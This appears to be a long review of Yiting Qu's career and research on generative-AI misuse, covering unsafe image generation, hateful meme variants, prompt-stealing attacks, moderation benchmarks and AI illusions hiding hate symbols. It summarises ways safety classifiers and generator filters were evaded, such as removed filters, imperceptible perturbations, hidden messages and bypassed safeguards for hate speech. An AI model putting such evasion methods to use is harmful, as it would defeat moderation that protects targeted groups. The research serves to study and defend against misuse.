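# Yiting Qu: career and research on the misuse of generative AI

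## Who is Yiting Qu, and what has her career been so far?

Yiting Qu is a computer scientist who studies how people misuse generative AI. She researches harmful AI-generated images, hateful memes and AI-generated hate speech, and tests whether automatic moderation catches them. She received her doctorate in 2025 at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. A November 2026 paper lists her as an independent researcher.

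Qu led *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen et al., 2023), a study of how readily image generators produce unsafe images and hateful memes. She also led *UnsafeBench* (2025), in which she and her co-authors tested the programs meant to filter out such images. Her homepage also lists work on new security risks, including prompt stealing, in which an attacker recovers the text description behind someone else's generated image. She has also worked on countermeasures, such as tracing hateful memes online and detecting fake images.

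### From management to computer security

Qu studied management before she moved to computer science. According to her CV, she has a bachelor's degree in management from Shandong University, where she studied from 2014 to 2018, and a master's in economics and management from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which she finished in 2021. Suguo Du advised her in Shanghai.

Her first publication dates from her master's years. In 2020 the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* published "Automatic Permission Optimization Framework for Privacy Enhancement of Mobile Applications", with Qu as first author and Du among her five co-authors. Permissions are the phone settings that let an app reach the camera, the contact list or the user's location. An app with more permissions than it needs can collect data that its users never meant to share, and the paper is about adjusting permissions automatically to protect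 privacy. It does not concern generative AI, but it shows that she worked on security and privacy before she moved to Germany. It is also the only journal article in her publication list. Her later work has appeared at conferences or as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

### The doctorate at CISPA

CISPA is a national research centre in the Helmholtz Association, which groups Germany's large state-funded research centres. It has offices in Saarbrücken and nearby St. Ingbert, in Saarland, and lists its fields as cybersecurity, privacy and trustworthy AI. In Germany mainly universities have the right to award doctorates, so CISPA's doctoral students do their research at the centre and receive their degrees from Saarland University. Qu's CV lists her doctorate as "Awarded by Saarland University", and Minxing Zhang, another CISPA doctoral student, also names the university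 as the one granting the degree. It is therefore correct to describe Qu's doctorate as either "at CISPA" or "from Saarland University".

She joined in November 2021 with Michael Backes and Yang Zhang as her supervisors. According to CISPA, Backes has been a professor at Saarland University since 2005 and became CISPA's founding director in 2017. He and the centre agreed to part ways in September 2026, according to its *Management* page. Zhang came to CISPA in 2017 as a postdoctoral researcher under Backes and has held a tenured post there, equivalent to a full professorship, since May 2023. His research covers both the security of machine learning and the study of online misinformation and hateful memes, and Qu's work combines these two areas.

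The timing of Qu's start affected what she could study, and perhaps her choice of subject. When she started, few members of the public could use a capable image generator. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run, came out nine months later, in August 2022. Her first doctoral paper, accepted that December, examined how hateful memes change as they spread on the web. She and her colleagues had put their study of prompt stealing online by January 2023, and the CCS conference accepted *Unsafe Diffusion* in May 2023.

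Qu defended her dissertation on 22 May 2025. The Saarbrücken Graduate School of Computer Science's *PhD Thesis Defenses 2025* (2025) lists its title as *Mitigating Risks in Real-World and AI-Generated Visual Content*. It brings together four studies of images and of point clouds, which are sets of points that record the shape of a three-dimensional object. In the abstract, Qu argues that AI can help detect unsafe content but also makes such content faster and cheaper to produce. The graduate school names only Backes as adviser, whereas Qu says that Backes and Zhang co-supervised the doctorate.

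### Position since the doctorate

In November 2025 Qu announced that she would stay at CISPA as a postdoctoral researcher. Zhang (2026) lists her in his *CV* as a postdoc in his group from that month. Her homepage still listed that position in June 2026, with a note that she was looking for a job as a professor.

Two later papers suggest that Qu left the postdoctoral post between August and November 2026, although affiliations on papers can change before or after an actual move. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), an August study of hateful picture stories, lists her at CISPA. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), a November study of hateful images with animal characters, is the most recent dated evidence of her position. It lists her as "Independent Researcher", and Backes, Zhang and three other co-authors at CISPA. The paper does not explain the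 change, and there is no known public statement about it from Qu or CISPA. It is also unclear whether she has already accepted a post elsewhere.

### Regular co-authors

Backes and Zhang co-authored all nine conference papers that Qu published between 2023 and 2025. Most of her other regular collaborators come from Zhang's group, which had three postdoctoral researchers and 17 doctoral students in January 2026.

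Xinyue Shen, a doctoral student there since October 2022, led the papers on prompt stealing and on detectors of AI-written hate speech, and worked with Qu on *Unsafe Diffusion* and *UnsafeBench*. Shen's subject overlaps closely with Qu's, and in February 2026 Shen spoke in the University of Waterloo's online seminar *Securing AI Systems Against Real-World Misuse* (2026). Yixin Wu, also a doctoral student in the group, co-authored *UnsafeBench* and the hate-speech study. Wu's personal homepage lists two research focuses: building safe, private and secure AI systems, and preventing the misuse of AI-generated content. Xinlei He, who worked on the first two papers of Qu's doctorate, completed a doctorate under Zhang in 2023 and is now a full professor at Wuhan University.

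Savvas Zannettou is Qu's main collaborator from outside CISPA. He works at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and studies hateful and misleading content on the web. He co-wrote six of the nine conference papers, including every one with hateful memes or hate speech in its title.

### Publications

Computer security researchers publish their main work at conferences, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a preliminary report and the journal article is what counts. They submit a complete paper, a committee of researchers reviews it, and the organisers publish the accepted papers in full; *Unsafe Diffusion*, for example, takes up 15 pages of the proceedings. Conferences have yearly deadlines and usually decide faster than journals, which suits a field where the systems under study change within months. In its profile of Zhang, CISPA counts four conferences among the top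 venues: CCS, NDSS, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which researchers call "Oakland" after the Californian city where it used to meet. CISPA also measures its own output in conference papers, reporting 1,291 in total, 373 of them at six leading venues for security, privacy and cryptography.

Peer review takes time, and authors often post a preprint well before the conference. The prompt-stealing paper was online 13 months before USENIX Security accepted it, and *UnsafeBench* appeared as a technical report in 2024, a year before its conference version. The models tested in these papers are therefore likely to be older than the publication year suggests.

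The table shows Qu's main papers and her position in each author list. In her field, the first author has usually done most of the work, and supervisors are listed last by convention.

| Year | Paper | Venue | First author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Automatic Permission Optimization Framework* | IEEE Internet of Things Journal | Yes |
| 2023 | *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning* | IEEE Security and Privacy | Yes |
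| 2023 | *Unsafe Diffusion* | CCS | Yes |
| 2024 | *FAKEPCD: Fake Point Cloud Detection via Source Attribution* | AsiaCCS | Yes |
| 2024 | *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* | USENIX Security | No (second) |
| 2025 | *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts Across Modalities* | USENIX Security | Yes |
| 2025 | *HateBench* | USENIX Security | No (third) |
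| 2025 | *From Meme to Threat* | USENIX Security | No (third) |
| 2025 | *UnsafeBench* | CCS | Yes |
| 2025 | *Hate in Plain Sight* | ICCV (computer vision) | Yes |
| 2026 | *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* | Preprint | No (third) |
| 2026 | *AnimalFarm* | Preprint | No (fourth) |

Qu led six of the nine conference papers. Doctoral students from Zhang's group were first authors on the other three and on both preprints from 2026.

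### Reviewing and teaching

Qu has reviewed for conferences since 2022, the first full year of her doctorate. She began with CCS and its Asian sister conference, along with a workshop on AI and security. By 2024 she was also reviewing for IEEE Security and Privacy and for large machine-learning and computer-vision conferences such as ICLR and CVPR. She has reviewed for one journal, *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*. In 2025 she sat on the artifact evaluation committee of USENIX Security, whose members check that the code and data behind accepted papers are available and work. In April 2026 she was invited to join the 2027 program committee of PETS, a privacy conference, and in June that of USENIX. Program committee members review submissions and help decide which to accept.

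Qu worked as a teaching assistant for a lecture course on statistics and machine learning in the winter of 2020. At CISPA, in the summer of 2024, she assisted with a seminar on disinformation and with Zhang's lecture course *Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The course covers extracting private training data from a model, planting hidden triggers in it, copying it, and making it produce toxic output. Shen and Wu have also been assistants on the course.

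### Terms and measures

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description. Stable Diffusion and many similar models do this by diffusion. In training, a neural network learns to remove random noise that has been added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by the description. The description is called a prompt, the general term for the text, sometimes with an image, that a user gives a generative model.

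In Qu's papers, an image is unsafe if it falls into one of the harmful categories the study listed in advance. *Unsafe Diffusion* lists five categories and *UnsafeBench* lists eleven, so their percentages of unsafe images are not directly comparable. A hateful meme is a widely copied image, often altered as it spreads, that attacks a group, or a person as a member of that group. Many of these memes look harmless to someone who does not know the reference, which makes them hard to moderate.

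Two kinds of program can moderate images. An image safety classifier labels an image safe or unsafe, and some also identify the kind of harm. A vision-language model is more general. It takes images and text as input and produces text, so a moderator can ask it whether a picture is hateful and why.

Several of these tools depend on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that act as coordinates. Training on a large collection of captioned images adjusts these coordinates so that an image and its own caption lie close together and mismatched pairs lie far apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A photograph of a dog should score higher with the text "a dog" than with "a tax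 form". Researchers can use the same measure to search millions of images for variants of one meme.

To judge a classifier, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with known correct labels. Suppose the collection has 1,000 images, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 80 images, of which 60 really are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful: 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of harmful images that the classifier flags: 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

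F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either is low. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 images would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.10, so its F1 score would be about 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55. Accuracy, the share of all images labelled correctly, can also mislead. A program that flagged nothing would label 900 of the 1,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but would catch no harmful ones.

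All these scores depend on correct labels, and for hateful content the labels come from people, who can disagree. Fleiss' kappa measures how much several labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance, so full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If pairs of labellers agree 90% of the time and half of all labels are "unsafe", chance would produce 50% agreement and kappa is 0.80. If only a tenth of the labels are "unsafe", chance would produce 82% agreement, and the same 90% gives a kappa of about 0.44.

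## What did her first studies show about the misuse of image generators?

When Qu arrived at CISPA, people still made hateful memes by hand, and her first study there was about tracing them. She then studied image generators.

### Tracing hateful memes on 4chan

Hateful memes are hard to block because people keep changing them. Someone adds a flag or a politician's hair to a known picture, and the new version attacks a new target and may no longer match the copy a moderation system has on file. In *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023), Qu, He and colleagues looked for a way to find such variants automatically. Their main example was the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature. They searched 12.5 million image-text pairs from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for racist and toxic posts.

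The method relies on arithmetic with CLIP embeddings. A program can add two embeddings number by number, and the sum tends to lie near images that combine both subjects:

embedding of the variant ≈ embedding of the original meme + embedding of the added image

For example, adding a photograph of a man in a sombrero to the caricature should give a result close to a version of the caricature wearing a sombrero. Qu and her co-authors call the added image the "influencer", and they searched the 4chan images for pairs of a variant and an influencer that fit the equation. They could also have the program add the name of a country, person or organisation to the meme instead of an image, and then look for the nearest image.

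*On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes* reports 3,321 such pairs. A manual check of 100 found the variant correct in 78% of cases and the influencer in 53%. Roughly 2,600 of the variants are therefore probably real, but the method correctly identifies the picture behind a variant only about half the time. That may be good enough for the intended use, in which the program flags likely new variants and a human moderator decides, but it is weaker evidence about how memes evolve. The check also doesn't estimate how many variants the search missed.

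### Five categories of unsafe image

When Qu and colleagues began *Unsafe Diffusion*, researchers had no agreed definition of an unsafe image, so the team derived its categories from the images themselves. They expected to find harmful requests on 4chan and on Lexica, a public gallery of generated images and their prompts, so they collected 4,047 prompts from the two sites. They gave these to Stable Diffusion with its safety filter removed and generated 12,141 images, three per prompt. Q16, an existing detector of inappropriate images, flagged 4,840 of them.

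A clustering program then sorted the flagged images into 16 groups by the closeness of their CLIP embeddings. Two authors examined the ten most typical images in each group, described each in a few words and merged the descriptions into themes. Their agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. Five themes were unsafe: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The sixth held 68 of the 160 images, which had no evident unsafe content even though Q16 had flagged them. Many of these showed only unreadable text.

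Two of the five categories are broader than their names suggest. "Disturbing" includes distorted faces, so a generator that draws faces badly can score high without any harmful request. "Political" includes any picture of a politician or a street protest. This follows OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E generators, but many people would not call such pictures unsafe. The authors acknowledge that their list also leaves out some categories, such as self-harm.

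### How often generators produced unsafe images

The main experiment used four generators that anyone could download: Stable Diffusion 1.4, its relative Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini, and a model labeled "DALL·E 2" in the results tables. The last was an open replica, because OpenAI had not released the original for download. The paper explains this, but a reader who sees only the tables could think the results came from OpenAI's model.

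Qu and her co-authors assembled four sets of prompts. They took 500 toxic sentences from 4chan and found 404 prompts on Lexica by searching for 66 keywords related to the five categories. They wrote another 30 by inserting harmful phrases into a fixed sentence. For comparison, they added 500 neutral captions from MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Each generator produced three images per prompt, for a total of 17,208 images.

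To label that many images, the authors built their own classifier. Three of them labelled 800 generated images by hand, 60% for training and the rest for testing. The classifier passes an image's CLIP embedding to five small neural networks, one for each category. In the test it reached a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.78 and an F1 score of 0.82, compared with an F1 score of 0.55 for Stable Diffusion's own filter.

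That comparison favours the new classifier, which had learned from the same kind of images and the same definition of "unsafe". When the authors trained Q16 on their labels as well, its F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.80, so most of the advantage came from the labels rather than the new design. The labels were uncertain, since the three labellers agreed with a kappa of only 0.49. The authors list possible bias from hand labelling among their limitations. They labelled the images themselves to avoid exposing outsiders to them, and because they thought untrained workers would lack the necessary background.

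The classifier flagged the following percentages of images as unsafe:

| Prompts | Images | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | DALL·E 2 replica | DALL·E mini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 6,000 | 18.13 | 22.00 | 7.67 | 15.53 | 15.83 |
| Lexica | 4,848 | 39.27 | 24.75 | 13.61 | 33.25 | 27.72 |
| Fixed sentence | 360 | 68.89 | 30.00 | 26.67 | 76.67 | 50.56 |
| Neutral captions | 6,000 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
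| All prompts | 17,208 | 18.92 | 15.53 | 7.16 | 16.64 | 14.56 |

The overall rate of 14.56% depends heavily on the mix of prompts. More than a third of the images came from neutral captions, and only 2% from the prompts the authors wrote to provoke unsafe output. The rate is about 22.1% without the neutral captions, and would be about 23.7% if all four sets of prompts counted equally. The authors wanted to measure the worst case, in which someone is trying to get an unsafe image, so none of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user would see one.

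The 0.50% for neutral captions comes closest to measuring how often innocent use produces unsafe images, but it is probably too high. When the researchers checked the images in that group, about 30 in all, they found that only some were really unsafe.

The Lexica result is more informative about real behaviour because Stable Diffusion users wrote those prompts. Only 1% of the prompts counted as toxic, yet more than a quarter of the resulting images were unsafe, so a filter that looks for toxic wording would miss most such requests. However, the broad political category inflates this result. The paper's example from the Lexica set describes Donald Trump smiling and holding a bunch of emeralds.

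OpenAI's real DALL·E 2 had a much lower rate of unsafe images than the replica. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) later gave it the same prompts and applied Qu's classifier to the results. The rate was 0.1% for the 4chan prompts and 4.3% for the fixed-sentence prompts, compared with 7.67% and 26.67% for the replica. The researchers attribute the low rates largely to OpenAI's filters, which block many requests before the model generates an image. The rates in *Unsafe Diffusion* therefore describe models without safeguards, and anyone can run a downloaded model that way.

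### Is the training data to blame?

Qu and colleagues call unsafe training images the root cause of unsafe output. They sampled 700,000 images from each generator's training data, and their classifier flagged between 3.46% and 5.80% of them as unsafe, depending on the generator.

Most of these were political images. In Stable Diffusion's training data, for example, the classifier flagged 5.29% of images as unsafe and 3.99% as political. The other four categories together made up at most 1.4% of images there, and at most 2.3% in any of the four samples. These shares are small enough for classifier errors to matter. The precision and recall in the authors' test imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe images in that test. This error rate must have been far lower for the neutral captions, where the classifier flagged only 0.50% of all images. The rate for the training data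 could be anywhere in between.

If unsafe training images drove unsafe output, generators with more of them should produce more unsafe images. The authors tested this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. For every pair of generators, it checks whether the one with the higher share of unsafe training images also has the higher rate of unsafe output. Four generators make six pairs. Two pairs agreed and four disagreed:

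tau = (2 − 4) / 6 ≈ −0.33

The mismatch was clearest in DALL·E mini, which had the smallest share of hateful images in its training data, 0.06%, but the largest share among the images it generated, 2.72%.

A tau of −0.33 from four generators is too little evidence to show a negative relationship, or to rule out a positive one. The authors conclude that training data explains why generators can produce unsafe images at all, but not why some produce more than others. The first claim is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. Testing it would require training the same generator with and without the unsafe images and comparing the output.

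The authors suggest that the generators differ because some understand harmful prompts better. They used BLIP, a captioning model, to score how well each image matched its prompt. The replica of DALL·E 2 had the lowest score (0.31, compared with 0.37 to 0.40 for the other three) and the lowest rate of unsafe images. This comparison too covers only four models, but the 2026 study supports the explanation.

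### Making hateful memes

The second half of *Unsafe Diffusion* examines whether someone could use an image generator to produce new variants of a hateful meme aimed at a chosen person or group. Typing only a meme's name rarely reproduced the meme. When Qu and her co-authors gave four generators the names of 20 popular memes, three reproduced none of them. DALL·E mini reproduced four, including Pepe the Frog, a cartoon frog that is also used as a hate symbol.

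They then combined Stable Diffusion with three published image-editing methods to make variants of two memes, Pepe and the Happy Merchant. They compared these with 150 human-made variants from the earlier meme study. Two authors judged 300 of the generated images by hand, counting an image as a success if it kept the features of the original meme and clearly showed the intended target.

The best method succeeded in 24% of cases and the other two in 9% and 10%. The 24% is based on 100 images, 50 for each meme, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 33%. This method worked for 15 of the 50 Happy Merchant images and 9 of the 50 Pepe images, a difference that could be due to chance.

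A success rate of one in four matters less here than it would for most software, because an abuser can generate many images and keep only the good ones. The authors argue that the main change is that people no longer need image-editing experience or as much time to make each variant.

They also describe the generated memes as comparable in quality to human-made ones, though by their own measures the match is only approximate. CLIP similarity between an image and the description of its target averaged 0.22 for the human-made variants and 0.16 to 0.18 for the generated ones. Images that showed the target more clearly also tended to keep less of the original meme.

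The paper ends with three possible remedies: cleaner training data, filters on prompts and checks on finished images.

### Stealing prompts

Misuse can also harm people who write prompts for a living. In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied online marketplaces where these people sell their prompts. A buyer sees a free sample image and pays for the prompt that produced it, so someone who can work out the prompt from the image doesn't need to pay. On PromptBase, one of these marketplaces, the top 50 sellers sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for an estimated $186,525, or roughly four dollars per prompt.

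A typical prompt has a subject, such as "cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest", followed by modifiers that set the style, such as "diffuse lighting" or an artist's name. The researchers collected 61,467 prompts and their images from Lexica. The prompts had an average of 11 modifiers, and the subject took up less than a quarter of the text. An ordinary captioning program can describe the subject, but it misses most of the prompt the buyer is paying for.

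Their attack, PromptStealer, therefore uses two models. One writes a description of the subject, and the other checks the image against a list of 7,672 common modifiers. The attack then combines the description and the matching modifiers into a new prompt. The researchers compared it with existing methods. CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool that searches for words matching an image, was the strongest of these on most measures.

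PromptStealer recovered a prompt's meaning and the look of its image better than the prompt's exact words. The cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the real and stolen prompts was 0.70, against 0.52 for CLIP Interrogator. For the modifiers, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of modifiers the two prompts share divided by the number of different modifiers across both. PromptStealer scored 0.43 and CLIP Interrogator 0.01. For two prompts with 11 modifiers each, 0.43 would mean six or seven in common. The measure is strict, since it counts "digital art" and "digital painting" as different. Two people also compared original images with new ones made from the stolen prompts and rated their similarity 4.45 out of 5 on average, but they compared only ten originals.

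The most relevant test used ten prompts from real marketplaces. Modifier similarity fell to 0.22, or about four shared modifiers out of 11, but the raters still gave the images 4.05 out of 5, so a thief who only wants similar pictures may not need the exact text. However, ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers tried the attack on only two images each from Midjourney and the real DALL·E 2. On those four images, the attack picked up some style words but could not reliably identify the artists.

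Shen and colleagues also built a defence, PromptShield. It makes tiny changes to the sample image, invisible to a person, so that the attack no longer recognises the artists' names, the modifiers that matter most for style. The similarity score for artist names fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and the human rating of the copied images fell from 4.45 to 1.85. The similarity score for all modifiers together rose from 0.43 to 0.74, because the changes steer the attack towards the correct list of modifiers without the artists' names.

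PromptShield is not yet practical. The defender needs full access to the thief's model, and changes that the researchers designed against CLIP Interrogator did not protect well against PromptStealer. A thief can also weaken the defence by training on protected images. The researchers informed the marketplaces, and PromptBase responded with a tool that lets sellers watermark their samples.

### Newer generators

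The rates in *Unsafe Diffusion* are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe generators from 2022. The 2026 study by Leng and colleagues, who include Backes and Zhang but not Qu, reuses the paper's prompts and categories to test newer generators. The researchers compared two recent versions of Stable Diffusion with five multimodal language models, which can produce images as well as text. All seven are open models, and the researchers switched off any external safeguards. They used 1,184 prompts, 934 of them from *Unsafe Diffusion*, and generated 82,880 images.

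The multimodal models generally produced unsafe images more often. With longer, more detailed versions of the fixed-sentence prompts, 30.0% to 61.3% of their images were unsafe, compared with 28.0% and 20.0% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion.

Part of the gap exists because Stable Diffusion often failed to draw anything recognisable. For 50 complicated 4chan prompts, its two versions produced garbled images 80.0% and 66.0% of the time, whereas no multimodal model exceeded 4.5%. The rates hardly changed when the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, so those words were not the main cause. The safety classifier labelled 99.4% of the garbled images from the unsafe prompts as safe. With prompts in Chinese, Stable Diffusion produced no unsafe images because it could not follow them. A low rate of unsafe images can therefore mean that a generator is bad at following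 instructions, as the 2023 results for the replica of DALL·E 2 also suggested.

Leng and colleagues repeated their measurements with Qu's 2023 classifier, which allows a fairly direct comparison on the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of images that it flagged as unsafe, with Janus Pro and VILA-U as examples of multimodal models:

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2023 study) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Janus Pro | VILA-U |
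|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 18.1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 38.7 |
| Lexica | 39.3 | 18.7 | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 68.9 | 41.0 | 70.0 | 60.7 |

The newer Stable Diffusion scores lower than the old one on all three sets, although garbled images probably explain much of the drop for 4chan. The two multimodal models score close to the 2023 level, and VILA-U scores well above it for 4chan. Small differences in the table mean little because the classifier is less accurate on newer images. It agreed with human labels on 73.5% of a sample of 400 newer images, compared with 90% in its original test. OpenAI's Moderation API, which Leng and colleagues used for their main results, agreed on 89.2%.

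Images from multimodal models were also harder to recognise as AI-generated. One detector identified more than 81% of the Stable Diffusion images made from MS COCO captions, but only 47.8% of those from Janus, another of the multimodal models. Training a detector on images from all seven generators raised its accuracy above 90% for each. Longer prompts then made some images harder to detect again. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% for the multimodal model TokenFlow, but stayed near 99.7% for the faster version of Stable Diffusion.

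## Can moderation systems recognise harmful content made by AI?

Between 2024 and 2026, Qu and her co-authors tested moderation systems in six studies. They found that the systems did best when the harm was obvious, and much worse when it depended on an artistic style, a hidden shape, the order of several pictures or an animal standing in for a person.

### Eleven kinds of unsafe image

As image generators spread, developers began filtering their output with existing safety classifiers, many of which had learned only from real-world images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such classifiers work on both real and AI-generated images. The researchers used 158 keywords to search Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, and LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. They collected 12,932 images. Two authors labelled each one, and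 a third helped settle disagreements. After discarding 2,786 images that they could not judge, such as blurred ones, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. The labellers' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.47. Even specialists often disagreed about what is unsafe, which limits what a classifier's score against these labels can show.

*UnsafeBench* compared five conventional classifiers, including the one from *Unsafe Diffusion*, with three vision-language models: OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. GPT-4V had the best overall F1 score, 0.709, ahead of InstructBLIP (0.559) and LLaVA (0.549). The conventional classifiers have no overall score because each covers only some of the eleven categories. Many researchers combine two of them, Q16 and the nudity detector NudeNet, and this pair scored 0.665 on the categories it covers.

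| Category | GPT-4V (F1) | Best of the eight (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Political | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Violence | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Harassment | 0.681 | 0.681 |
| Deception | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Self-harm | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Health | 0.492 | 0.575 |
| Spam | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Hate | 0.423 | 0.533 |

Hate was the hardest category. Q16 had the best score, but it missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V, the other leading system, missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Together with the F1 scores, these rates imply that about 43% of the images Q16 flagged as hateful were actually hateful, compared with about 28% for GPT-4V. Both systems missed 58 hateful images, including some with swastika tattoos or the Happy Merchant.

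GPT-4V's results also depended on the wording of the question. Its overall F1 score was 0.61 when the researchers asked only whether an image was safe, and about 0.7 when they included their definition of "unsafe". Checking 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, which they considered impractical for large collections.

### Paintings and picture grids

Several classifiers did worse on AI-generated images than on images from the web. Three detectors of sexual content scored between 0.650 and 0.833 on web images but between 0.596 and 0.727 on generated ones. For hate, Q16's score fell from 0.641 to 0.336 and GPT-4V's from 0.556 to 0.254. Part of the drop for hate may have another cause, because F1 scores also fall when a set contains a smaller share of hateful images. GPT-4V's overall score barely changed, and the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, which was trained on generated images,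 did better on them than on web images.

Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by their CLIP embeddings to find out why the classifiers got them wrong. Many of the AI-generated ones showed nudity or violence in the style of a painting, and others were grids of four or nine small pictures. A classifier trained on realistic single scenes has learned from few examples of either.

Qu and colleagues then tested this explanation on unsafe web images that the classifiers had identified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into an oil painting at six strengths, and also rearranged it into grids of three sizes. After they removed cases in which the editing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids grew larger. The sample is small, and accuracy could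 only fall because the classifiers had identified every original correctly. However, faint random noise changed almost none of the classifiers' correct answers in a separate test, so not every alteration has this effect.

Deliberate changes to the images, too small for a person to notice, lowered accuracy far more. The strongest attack reduced the five conventional classifiers' accuracy to almost zero on images they had previously classified correctly. The open vision-language models withstood it better, with accuracies between 47% and 71%.

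### PerspectiveVision

The researchers used 80% of their labelled images to build their own moderation tool, PerspectiveVision, and kept the rest for testing. They started from LLaVA and trained a small set of added weights, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. Each training example contained an image, a list of unsafe categories and the correct answer. They varied the lists, sometimes leaving out the category an unsafe image belonged to and changing the correct answer to "safe". This trained the model to apply the list it was given, so that a platform can choose which categories to enforce.

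PerspectiveVision scored an F1 of 0.844 on the study's test images, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. PerspectiveVision had an advantage because it was trained on images from the same collection, labelled by the same people. A simpler classifier built on CLIP scored 0.859 on the same test images but averaged only 0.752 on five outside datasets.

On those datasets, the reported averages are 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V. The simple means of the five individual scores are lower, at 0.815 and 0.789. Both sets of averages are weak evidence about false alarms, because the paper describes three of the five datasets as containing only unsafe images, and a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score on those three. None of the five is specifically about hate, the category that most needed improvement. PerspectiveVision's clearest gain was on the 800 generated images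 from *Unsafe Diffusion*, where it scored 0.675 and GPT-4V scored 0.577. It also withstood deliberate changes better than the original LLaVA.

All eight classifiers in the comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's best models can do.

### Messages hidden in a scene

An AI-generated optical illusion can hide a message in an ordinary picture. Up close, a viewer sees a street or a forest, but from a distance the light and dark areas form a word or a symbol. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether moderation systems could detect such pictures, which people had already used to spread Nazi symbols and antisemitic caricatures.

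The researchers combined 62 hateful words, phrases and symbols with 30 harmless scenes to make 1,860 images. Three members of the team judged that 1,571 of these (84.5%) contained the complete message, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.78. They noticed it immediately in 1,031 images, and in the other 540 only after blurring or shrinking them. They knew which messages to look for, so an ordinary viewer would probably notice fewer. Stable Diffusion's filter blocked only 3.0% of all the images.

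Q16 was again the best of six classifiers, but it caught only 20.9% of the images with hidden words and 24.5% of those with hidden symbols. None of the other five caught more than 4%. Among nine vision-language models, the highest rates were 10.2% for words and 9.0% for symbols. GPT-4o recognised all the messages when they were shown openly, but only 2% to 3% when they were hidden.

The models seem to struggle mainly with finding the hidden shape rather than judging it. When the authors hid single digits in harmless scenes, every vision-language model they tested named the digit in less than 10% of cases. CLIP, which many of these models use to process images, gave similar embeddings to pictures of the same scene regardless of the message hidden in them. The authors suggest this is because CLIP was trained on captions, which usually describe a picture's most obvious content.

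A simple defence is to blur the picture's details and then increase the contrast, which imitates stepping back from it. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These rates come from hateful images, so they don't show how many harmless pictures the systems would flag after the same treatment.

Qu and colleagues also trained a classifier on illusions, half of them harmless. It detected 94.7% of the hateful ones in testing, and its precision of 0.931 implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. They warn that the dataset may be too small for training, so a classifier could learn these examples instead of learning to recognise hateful illusions in general.

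A system can read every word of a meme and still miss its meaning, which often depends on a cultural reference. In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how well open vision-language models interpret hateful memes, using 39 memes and 12,775 responses. According to the paper's data record, they tested seven models and assessed how malicious users could exploit them.

### Hate speech written by language models

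Detectors of written hate speech did better. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, both with safeguards in place and with them bypassed. Three authors labelled 3,641 of the 7,838 texts that were not refusals as hateful. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.85.

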